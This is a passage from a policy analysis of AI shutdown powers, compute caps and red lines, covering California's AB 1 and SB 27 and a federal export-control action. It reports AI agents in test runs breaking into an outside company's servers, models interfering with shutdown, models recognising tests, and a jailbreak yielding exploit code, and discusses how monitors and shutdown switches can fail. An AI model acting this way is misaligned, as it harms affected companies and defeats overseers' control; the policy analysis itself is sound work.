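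Requiring companies to build a shutdown mechanism would be more effective if the state could also order them to use it, because a company may choose not to shut down a model, particularly one that earns most of its revenue. Without the requirement, a company ordered to shut a system down may have no reliable way to do so.

### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53. Under the bill, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or obtain information about one, according to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials could stop a company from training a model in an emergency.

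| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of all covered models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
| Who can decide on a shutdown | The developer | The developer | The developer or the Office of Emergency Services |
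| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours; one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Outside checks | Annual audits | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state |

The spending test would include companies that SB 53 treats as small. A new developer might spend $1 billion a year on research before it sells anything. With no revenue, it has only the lighter duties under SB 53, but AB 1 would count it as a large developer from the start. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text, gives the lower training threshold, which matches the EU's.

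AB 1 would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers to help check that assessment, whereas METR's team works at Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator who saw a test going wrong might then tell officials before the company had decided whether the problem was reportable.

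Bauer-Kahan wants the wider definition of incidents to cover the summer's cases. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to agents using a message board. If AB 1 had applied then, and if the discovery had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 28 June, 13 days before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. An official could then have ordered OpenAI to stop the test. However, OpenAI's staff had looked at the same evidence and let the test run, and a brief report from them might not have alarmed officials in Sacramento.

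Attorney General Rob Bonta's department co-sponsors the bill, and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author. Mowshowitz also lists endorsements from individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these do not commit their employers. Moses says AI companies tend to oppose giving a government the power to shut down their models, but in November expected some version to pass anyway.

White says in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. Moses explains that a new California law usually takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent. Without that vote, a bill passed in 2027 would probably apply from January 2028, a year and a half after the intrusion.

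### What a shutdown order has to settle

A statute can create an emergency power in one sentence, but that leaves much for the official who uses it to decide. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that identifying an emergency is a matter of judgement rather than measurement. The official would have to make that judgement under pressure, while the developer held most of the evidence.

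AB 1 would give the power to order a shutdown to the Office of Emergency Services, which can act faster than a court. The office already receives incident reports under SB 53, but it would need people who can read an agent's logs at night and judge whether they show an attack or an ordinary fault. A California ballot proposal summarised in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* would instead let a specialised commission issue emergency orders. A commission might develop more expertise, but it could lose hours if several members had to agree. One named official with a deputy, advised by the evaluators inside the company, would be quicker.

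RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A threshold based on actual damage would trigger a response too late for the harms that are hardest to stop. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* suggests a better basis, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. For example, if an agent fills a test server with useless files, staff can delete them later, but an agent that is collecting passwords to other companies' systems becomes harder to contain every hour, even though it may have done no damage yet.

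The law could allow a short, narrow stop when there are observable signs of danger, such as an agent acting outside its test environment, and require stronger evidence for a longer or broader stop. For example, an official might suspend a test for 48 hours based on one verified login to an outside system. To keep the model switched off for a month, the official would have to show that the company could not run it safely.

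An order to "shut down the model" could mean very different things. In early July 2026, an official who knew what OpenAI's agents were doing could have chosen among at least four orders.

| Order | What it would have stopped | Who else would have felt it |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the test machines from the package service | The agents' route to the internet | Researchers whose tests needed to install software |
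| Suspend the cybersecurity tests | The runs from which the agents attacked | OpenAI staff who needed the results |
| Stop every copy of the internal model | About 95 per cent of the agents involved | Anyone at OpenAI using that model for other work |
| Withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol as well | The remaining 5 per cent or so | Every customer of a public model |

Suspending the tests would have been the best choice. It would have prevented the attack with little disruption to anyone outside OpenAI, while withdrawing the public model would have affected all its customers to reach a small share of the agents. An order to disconnect the package service would have been even less disruptive, but it would have worked only if the agents had no other way out, and they had already found a second weakness after their first route was closed.

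A shutdown order also has to name the copies it covers, including modified versions, backups that could restart automatically, and copies that a cloud company runs for the developer. Otherwise the developer could obey the order and leave a near-identical model running.

*How quickly it must take effect.* An order could give the company an hour to stop every copy it knows about, a day to report where it has looked for others, and a week to finish the search. A single deadline would be either too slow for the known copies or impossible to meet for those the company has lost track of. No state order will be as fast as the automatic limits stockbrokers use. If an agent can do serious damage in 40 seconds, the company has to cut it off automatically, and the state's order can only keep it from starting again.

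Newsom's executive order raised the possibility of continual outside verification that a shutdown will work. The obvious method would be a live drill, which would give a regulator much better evidence than a written promise that a switch exists. An evaluator could choose a model without warning, ask the company to stop it, and time how long it took for the last copy to stop running. The evaluator would then search for copies missing from the company's list and check the next day that none had restarted. Bureau of AI advises companies to record who can disable each system, how long that takes and what stops working as a result.

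A company could permanently lose customers because of a mistaken shutdown order, so it needs a prompt hearing before someone who did not issue the order. But if the order were suspended during the appeal, the agent could finish what it was doing. It is better to stop the agent first and hold the hearing within days, with the order expiring automatically unless the state justifies renewing it. In the EU, the Commission must have evidence of a legal breach before it can order interim measures. California could let officials act without proof of a breach, since a new danger may not break any rule, but an early expiry date and a quick hearing would then be more important.

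The order also needs a penalty large enough to deter violations. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year from one model, or about $55 million a day. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals less than half an hour of that revenue. A company that doubted the danger could ignore the order and treat the fine as a minor expense. A daily penalty larger than the model's daily revenue would make ignoring the order unprofitable.

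### Putting the switch beyond the model's reach

Laboratory experiments give lawmakers reason to worry about how a model is switched off. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow it. The tests were artificial and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. They do show that a company should not rely on a model to stop when asked.

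Barrett and colleagues borrow a control scheme from safety engineering in which an actuator is the part that turns a decision into an effect. If staff stop an agent by sending it a message that it must read and obey, the agent is the actuator for its own shutdown. Any fault that makes the shutdown necessary may then also prevent it from working, even if the agent isn't trying to preserve itself. For example, an agent stuck in a loop may never read the message.

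A dependable switch cuts off what the model needs to run. Staff can use a separate system to stop the machines that run the model, cancel its access keys and block its network connections. That system must use credentials the model cannot obtain. If the shutdown controls had been on the research cluster that OpenAI's agents broke into in July, the agents might have been able to disable them.

The same precaution applies to the software that decides when to use the switch. AI developers increasingly use their models to monitor other copies of the same models. If officials order a company to stop a model that also runs its monitor, the company must either shut down the monitor too or fail to comply fully. It could avoid this by running the monitor on a different model, which would also be less likely to share the first model's faults.

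Switching off a model also does not undo what it has already done. If an agent has installed a program on someone else's server, that program will keep running without the agent. An order to contain an incident like the July intrusion therefore has to require the developer to stop the model, warn the owners of any systems the agent entered, and tell them what to look for. AB 1 could help because its emergency orders could also require disclosure.

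### When people depend on the system

The more useful a model becomes, the more harm a shutdown can do, and the slower an official will be to order one. The internal model in the July incident had no customers, but a public model may answer a hospital's telephones, check a bank's payments for fraud and write software for thousands of firms. If the state suddenly shuts it down, some of those organisations will have no staff ready to do the work.

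The state could be left with a shutdown power that it never dares to use against the most important models. SB 1047 would have addressed part of this problem by requiring developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. But developers usually do not know what their customers would lose, and many customers may not know until they try to work without the model.

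Companies can prepare before an emergency to reduce the disruption a shutdown would cause. A hospital could keep a second supplier, or practise having staff answer its telephones for a day. A developer could keep an older model ready to take over simple work, provided it did not have the same fault. The state could order a gradual withdrawal when the danger allowed it, starting by removing the agents' access to tools while still letting the model answer questions. In the July case, the danger came from agents that could run code and reach the internet, and a model without tools can do neither.

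These preparations cost money every year for an emergency that may not happen. A small firm that uses a model to draft letters should not have to pay for a spare supplier. The case for requiring such preparations is much stronger for a hospital or a power company, where an ordinary technical failure at the developer would cause the same disruption as a shutdown order.

### Openly released models and copies abroad

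Critics can point out that a shutdown order is ineffective once a developer has published a model's parameters for download, because thousands of people may have copies that the developer cannot shut down. The final version of SB 1047 accommodated this limit by applying its shutdown duty only to copies the developer controlled. RAND adds that openly released models are hard to monitor because people can modify and use them with little oversight, so the state might not even learn of an incident.

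The objection is correct about those copies, but it does not apply to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the one that led the July attack. The last practical chance to stop a dangerous open model is before its release, so for these models AB 1's required pre-release assessment is more valuable than its emergency orders. After release, the state could still ask large computing companies to stop particular customers from running the model, which would make big operations harder but would not affect copies on home computers.

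Copies abroad are a smaller problem when the developer still controls them. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. A state order to one of them could apply to its servers in both Ireland and Oakland, since the company can shut down both. The company might, however, challenge California's authority over business done elsewhere. California has much less influence over a foreign developer with no office or sales in the state, or over a thief who has copied a model's parameters. A shutdown duty cannot solve either problem, and better protection against theft would do more to address the second.

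### False alarms

Officials cannot shut down a service whenever a monitor raises an alert, because an AI company has far more warnings than emergencies. Anthropic's wider search for past incidents flagged millions of transcripts but found no further cases as serious as those it had already found. If a company ran a million sessions a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged one session in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms daily.

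Frequent mistakes would also weaken the power. Customers would press the state not to use it, and the company's staff might start to treat orders as a nuisance, as Knight Capital's staff did with the warning emails they left unread. An outsider who wanted to hurt a developer might even stage an incident to provoke a shutdown.

Narrow, short suspension orders are the best response to the risk of false alarms. Suspending one test for two days by mistake delays a company's work, while the failure to suspend OpenAI's tests in late June allowed an attack on another company. An official can therefore reasonably accept several mistaken suspensions to prevent one such attack, but the same reasoning does not justify withdrawing a public model on weak evidence.

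A harder objection is that the power to order a shutdown could discourage honest reporting. Under AB 1, the state would depend on developers to report incidents within 24 hours, and a developer that expected a report to lead to a shutdown would have a reason to play down the incident or avoid investigating it. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by providing for narrower orders when developers report promptly and much larger penalties when they conceal incidents. The bill's embedded evaluators and stronger whistleblower protections would also help by giving the state a way to learn about unreported incidents.

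## Caps, red lines and bans on dangerous capabilities

A shutdown order works only while people can still carry it out. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want limits that apply before any system is capable enough to resist. Their proposals range from a cap on the computing power a company may use for AI research to a ban on building certain agents. Lawmakers who adopt such a limit have to decide what is too dangerous before it has harmed anyone.

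### The argument for not building some agents

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024) that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", systems that choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. The main example is an agent that learns by seeking reward. If people can withhold the reward, an agent that plans far better than they do has a reason to take that power away from them.

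Cohen and his co-authors argue that testing such an agent, as a regulator normally would, is either dangerous or uninformative. If the testers give the agent a real chance to escape control, it may take it. If they do not, its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with such a chance. Cohen and his co-authors propose that regulators instead list dangerous capabilities, estimate the resources needed to build an agent with those capabilities, and prohibit agents built with that level of resources.

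Their conclusion depends on five premises: developers will build agents that plan over long periods better than people do; such agents will have a reason to resist control; tests will not reveal this; developers have no other way to show that the agents are safe; and governments can recognise the dangerous agents in advance.

Agents have moved quickly towards long-term planning since 2024, and those in the July intrusion worked together for days. But they did not plan better than people, since the break-in gained them nothing.

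The same episode partly supports the premise about motive, since the agents attacked other people's systems in pursuit of a score. But they were trying to pass particular tests, and nothing published suggests that they sought lasting control over their own rewards. A few refused to take part, which an agent seeking only reward would have had no reason to do.

The evidence on testing is mixed. OpenAI's test was of the dangerous kind because it gave agents an opening, which they used on an outside company. But tests have also revealed a great deal. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the security of its summer tests. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving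 AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents involving lost control of models or access to outside networks. If agents could reliably hide their tendencies until testing ended, there would not be so many known incidents. Today's systems are therefore probably not the paper's "sufficiently capable" agents, although some already seem to recognise tests.

The premise that developers have no substitute for testing has held up better. METR's low-risk verdict on Anthropic's models depended mainly on their limited capabilities, so it may not hold as the models become more capable. Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps, but only while the reasoning stays readable and reflects what the model is doing.

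The evidence supports the warning about relying on tests more strongly than it supports a ban. A ban requires governments to draw a line between permitted and forbidden agents, and the premise that they can do so is the weakest of the five.

### Red lines and how to show compliance

A red line prohibits a behaviour or capability whatever its benefits. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a March 2025 article by a group that included Russell, separates unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. Rules on uses, such as the EU's limits on AI-based video surveillance, restrict people, while rules on behaviours restrict what the system may do, even at a person's request. For example, an agent must not spy through someone's webcam even if that would help it with a legitimate task.

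The group wants each red line to be clear enough to measure, to cover obviously and severely harmful conduct, and to apply everywhere. It discusses nine candidates without endorsing them as law. Of these, bans on self-replication and on breaking into computer systems bear most directly on human control. A ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction would cover obviously harmful conduct but is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends.

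The Global Call for AI Red Lines, presented at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

Suppose a law forbids AI agents from breaking into computer systems, and a developer must show before release that its new agent complies. The developer first needs a definition of a break-in. Its agent may log in to thousands of systems a day with permission, and security firms may pay to have it attack their own systems. The rule therefore has to depend on whether the system's owner agreed. An agent can be mistaken about this, as Claude Opus 4.7 was when it attacked a real company that shared a name with a fictional target.

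The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer might argue that the agent cannot contact unapproved addresses, that training has made an attack unlikely, and that a separate monitor would detect an attempt and shut the agent down automatically. The World Economic Forum calls formal proof the gold standard. A formal proof shows mathematically that software has a certain property. A developer might be able to prove that its network filter blocks every unapproved address. Proving that a large model will never attack an approved address is much harder, and no developer has done it.

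Testing can fill only part of the gap. If an agent attempts no break-ins in 3 million independent test sessions, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one attempt per million sessions, provided the agent behaves the same way outside the test. If customers run a million sessions a day, a rate just under that limit would still produce about one attempt a day.

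An absolute red line therefore requires more proof than a developer can give for a capable agent. The regulator must either refuse permission or accept a small risk and rely on monitoring and penalties to manage it. The World Economic Forum's group wants compliance to be difficult, because a red line that developers could satisfy with a simple output filter would not improve their engineering. In practice, the regulator would probably start with the parts a developer can prove, such as the filter, and require that the agent have no other route to the outside.

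### SB 27's cap on research computing

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California on 7 December 2026, the same day as AB 1. The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. Becker fears "an explosive growth in capabilities that would blow through our ability to control it" (Focal News, *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills*, 2026). The bill would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and delay their use of new models in that research, but it would not prohibit self-improvement.

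The most detailed public analysis of SB 27 is *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, which gives their criticisms particular weight. The limits would apply to a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker says this would cover the five fastest-moving labs but does not name them.

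From 1 April 2027, such a developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank.

To see how the cap would work, imagine a company with 100 million chip-hours of computing a month, where a chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. In an example of a company under no limits, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, put 66 per cent of computing into work that improves capabilities. In their example of a slowdown, the figure is 20 per cent, with 51 per cent for customers. If the legislature chose 20 per cent, the imaginary company's month might change like this:

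| Use of computing | Before the cap | Under a 20 per cent cap |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 66 million chip-hours | 20 million |
| Serving customers | 19 million | 51 million |
| Safety research, safeguards and other work | 8 million | 22 million |
| Idle | 7 million | 7 million |

The company loses 46 million research hours a month, about 70 per cent of what it had. If computing were the only constraint, a research project that once took ten months would now take 33.

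However, the cap limits the share of computing spent on research, not the amount. For every four chip-hours the company adds for other work, it can use one more for research. Once it had 330 million chip-hours in total, it could again spend 66 million on research. It would reach that point in about 21 months if its computing doubled every year. The cap would be most restrictive for a company with few customers, because such a company does little computing besides research.

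The outcome also depends on how the company measures computation. Lifland and colleagues warn that the bill lets each developer choose its own method, so a developer could pick the one that makes its research look smallest. Dean and Larsen describe a stricter system. Under it, the company logs the owner, chips and time for every job, as well as the code and data for research jobs. Software and staff sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor checks them.

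Dean and Larsen consider even this system too weak against a company determined to cheat, but they think additional measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, the imaginary company could still hide 6 million chip-hours, which would put its research 30 per cent above the cap.

SB 27 would require companies to publish monthly reports on their computing, their models' capabilities and surveys of their employees. Independent checks on those reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the state would have no power of its own to audit them before then. The attorney general could seek court orders and daily fines of up to $1 million for each violation or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, though the bill leaves that percentage blank too.

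### SB 27's delay on using new models

SB 27 would also impose a waiting period, of a length still to be decided, before a developer could use a new model in its own AI research. During that time, the developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs and trains frontier models. It could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security.

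If the period were 90 days and a company finished a model on 1 June, customers could use the model at once, but the company's engineers could not use it to improve their training software until 30 August. If the company changed the model on 1 August, the period would restart and run until 30 October. Each model would therefore be at least 90 days old before it could help build the next, which would slow this cycle even if AI did all the research.

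Both limits have a large gap because they apply only to work with models above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think training methods improve so quickly that a new model below the threshold could already outperform the older, larger models developers could use during a delay of several months. A developer could use the small model for its research without waiting. The developer might also let an outside start-up do research with its newest model and later benefit from the results. Lifland and colleagues want lawmakers to remove or revise the exemption for smaller models.

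Lorica is skeptical of related proposals that would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model internally. Customers' experience may be a poor guide to what happens when a model gets access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. SB 27 would not require public use, so a developer could leave the model unused during the wait, but nobody would learn much unless the developer spent that time on tests. Lorica considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

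From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could slow development in other ways or require that a minimum share of computing go to safety. It would review the cap and the delay every quarter. Before setting any new limit, it would have to make formal findings and review less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Those conditions protect companies from arbitrary decisions but make a quarterly review harder to finish on time.

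SB 27 would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing an internal model and the bill would allow tests during the waiting period. The bill addresses how soon more capable models arrive but does not cover how securely companies contain the models they already have.

The bill's dates are also ambitious. After the session starts in January, lawmakers would have less than three months to pass it before the cap begins, and they would need the two-thirds vote for urgent laws. Lifland and colleagues worry that even an April start may be too late. One of them puts the most likely arrival of a superhuman AI researcher around May 2027. They estimate that the bill could gain about a year, which they call quite optimistic.

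Other lawmakers want to go further. Mowshowitz notes that SB 11, introduced the same day, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

### The federal bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits.

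Banning precursor traits is meant to let officials act before a system can outwit them. If the ban covered only a finished superintelligence, they might have to enforce it against a system that already could.

*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason in November, objected that the traits describe systems that already exist. This problem would be hard to avoid with any list of traits connected with resisting control. A ban on every model that can get around its developer's restrictions would cover GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on public sale that ran some of the OpenAI agents that did this in July. A ban on models that interfere with being shut down would have covered several leading models from 2025, judging by Palisade Research's experiments.

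A supporter could answer that such systems should be illegal. That position is coherent, but the bill would then ban part of today's industry and burden current customers in ways that a ban on a future system would not. Congress could instead prohibit a trait only in systems capable enough to do severe damage with it. This would exempt a weak chatbot that sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, but officials would have to measure how capable each system was.

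In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would require Congress to define self-improvement instead of superintelligence.

### What counts as self-improvement

Lorica, who is generally cautious about new AI regulation, asks whether a company breaks a ban on self-improvement when it uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or when an agent runs experiments and selects the best results. He distinguishes an AI system that makes a bounded improvement from one that improves the process that produces further improvements.

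The distinction is useful but hard to apply. Making training software 5 per cent faster looks like a bounded repair, but an agent that does this also improves the process, because every later model will train faster. A company could make a hundred such changes in a month, each of them routine, and end up with a research programme that can run almost without its researchers.

A ban could depend on how much people contribute. For instance, it might apply once agents choose the experiments, run them and adopt the results without a person's approval. But companies could avoid such a ban with a token approval.

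SB 27 avoids much of this difficulty because it limits computing and access to new models whether a person or an agent directs the research. It still needs a boundary between research that improves capabilities and other work. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition, and they count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with computing it has labelled as something else. That is probably right for a large training run, which is hard to disguise, but less convincing for a small experiment that leads to a better training method.

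### Measuring capability by computation

Legislators use training computation as a stand-in for capability because a company can count it before the model exists. Computation becomes a weaker indicator of capability over time, and critics object to using it for opposite reasons.

In October, the technology investor David Sacks objected to a federal draft that he attributes to Anthropic and that also uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicts that it will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". As computing gets cheaper, more small companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, worry about powerful models that stay below it.

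Both can be right. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would take 10^25 in 2028, and SB 27's limits would no longer cover it. Meanwhile, a start-up could use more than 10^25 operations on a mediocre model. SB 27's spending test addresses Sacks's concern, since few start-ups spend $1 billion a year on research, but it doesn't bring efficient models under the law. Regularly lowering the computation threshold would cover more of them, but also more harmless models.

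Direct tests of what a model can do would, in principle, be more accurate than measuring computation. But they come after training, when a ban on building the model is too late, and a model may perform below its ability. A sensible law would use computation to decide which developers must notify the regulator and submit to tests, then use the results and other evidence to decide which limits apply.

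### Companies that move and benefits that come late

A strict limit in one place could push research to another. SB 27 applies to a developer's overall use of computing, so moving servers to another state would not obviously avoid the cap. But California's reach is as limited here as it is for shutdown orders, and a foreign rival with no business in the state could ignore the cap.

Supporters reply that the limits would reduce the pressure on companies to hurry. White quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in favour of SB 27, as saying that companies neglect basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind". If all five leading labs had to slow down together, none would lose ground to the others. This argument weakens as competitors outside the law catch up. Lifland and colleagues therefore value the bill partly for the time it could give governments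 to reach federal and international agreements.

Slower research also means more deaths and lower living standards than faster research would bring. If faster progress would produce a medicine that saves 50,000 lives a year, a one-year delay would mean about 50,000 more deaths, and supporters of the delay have to show that it is likely to prevent something worse. They can point out that SB 27 leaves existing models on sale and frees computing power to serve customers. In the worked example, customers get more than twice as much computing power as before, which could make current models cheaper for a hospital or a laboratory. This would reduce the loss, but would not replace discoveries that require a better model.

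The size of the loss also depends on what the law prohibits. Cohen and his co-authors would ban only highly capable long-term planning agents, so a company could still build a model that predicts how proteins fold. The federal bill's pause on advanced development is much broader, so it needs a stronger justification.

### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject both sides of the usual argument, disagreeing with people who expect superintelligence to remake society and with those who defend the status quo. They regard AI as a transformative technology whose capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on people and organisations, which take time to change how they work.

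They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They are cautious partly because of what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. A model can train on millions of programming problems and get immediate feedback on whether each solution works. It gets no such feedback on which research question is worth a year's effort or how a hospital should reorganise its wards.

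They propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means withstanding harm and recovering from it, whichever system caused it. Hugging Face, for example, stopped the July attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. A government that helped thousands of smaller organisations do the same would protect them against criminals as well as escaped agents, without having to define self-improvement or guess the right FLOP threshold.

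The approach also works against systems that no cap can reach, such as an agent built abroad or run on a home computer. If the fear of superintelligence turns out to be mistaken, the spending will still have improved security, whereas an unnecessary cap would only have delayed useful research.

The disagreement with supporters of SB 27 is largely about what happens inside AI companies. Hospitals and banks adopt new methods slowly, but a leading AI lab is eager to change how it works and can put a new model to use within days. So the friction that Kapoor and his co-authors expect to slow AI's effects is likely to be weakest in AI research itself. Their answer has to depend on models doing worse at the open-ended parts of that research. That assumption is harder to rely on than it was a year ago, because METR found that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early-warning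 threshold for automated research.

Resilience also depends on being able to recover. A company can restore its servers after a break-in, but nobody has a plan for recovering from a loss of control that people can no longer interrupt. A limit on development would therefore have to work before such a loss occurs. The monthly reports that SB 27 requires could help determine whether one is getting closer, because they would show how much computing power each lab devotes to research and how much its employees think AI is speeding up their work.

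## Federal intervention in the United States without a dedicated AI law

No federal statute deals specifically with frontier AI models, so officials have relied on export controls, informal requests and consumer protection law. In June 2026 the Trump administration's Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models off the market by letter, using export rules designed mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. This required no new law, whereas SB 27 and the proposed federal ban on superintelligence would both need a legislature to act.

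### A voluntary review before release

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could volunteer such models for government testing. The government would test a model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to "trusted partners", which the government would help choose.

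If a company planned to give a new model to banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could start testing it at the beginning of September. Testers who found it alarmingly good at breaking into computers could ask for stronger safeguards or fewer partners, but the order gives them no power to require either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks.

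The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. That disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the company received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

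Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off every customer.

| Period (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | Selected partners | Unreleased |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
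| 26–30 June | No customers | Organisations on an approved list | About 20 partners |
| 1–8 July | General public | Approved organisations, with more under discussion | Small group of partners |
| After 8 July | General public | Approved organisations, with more under discussion | Cleared for broad release |

No other government measure against a frontier model has worked as quickly. The European Commission, by comparison, first used its new powers to send out questions.

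### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect immediately. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve even those with no connection to military intelligence or the listed countries.

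The rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave the model's parameters to a German engineer in San Francisco, that would probably count as an export to Germany. But a German customer who types a question sees only the answer, and regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

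The government can respond that a foreign laboratory could ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. According to the essay, this argument is a stretch because the rules do not treat releasing finished software as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the software.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more willing to accept the government's authority, calling it at least plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. But Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricts the models and does not mention particular answers. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have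 needed to do if existing law clearly covered such access.

A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to settle the question.

### Misuse by people was the stated concern

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Outside the letter, the dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found. It led Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

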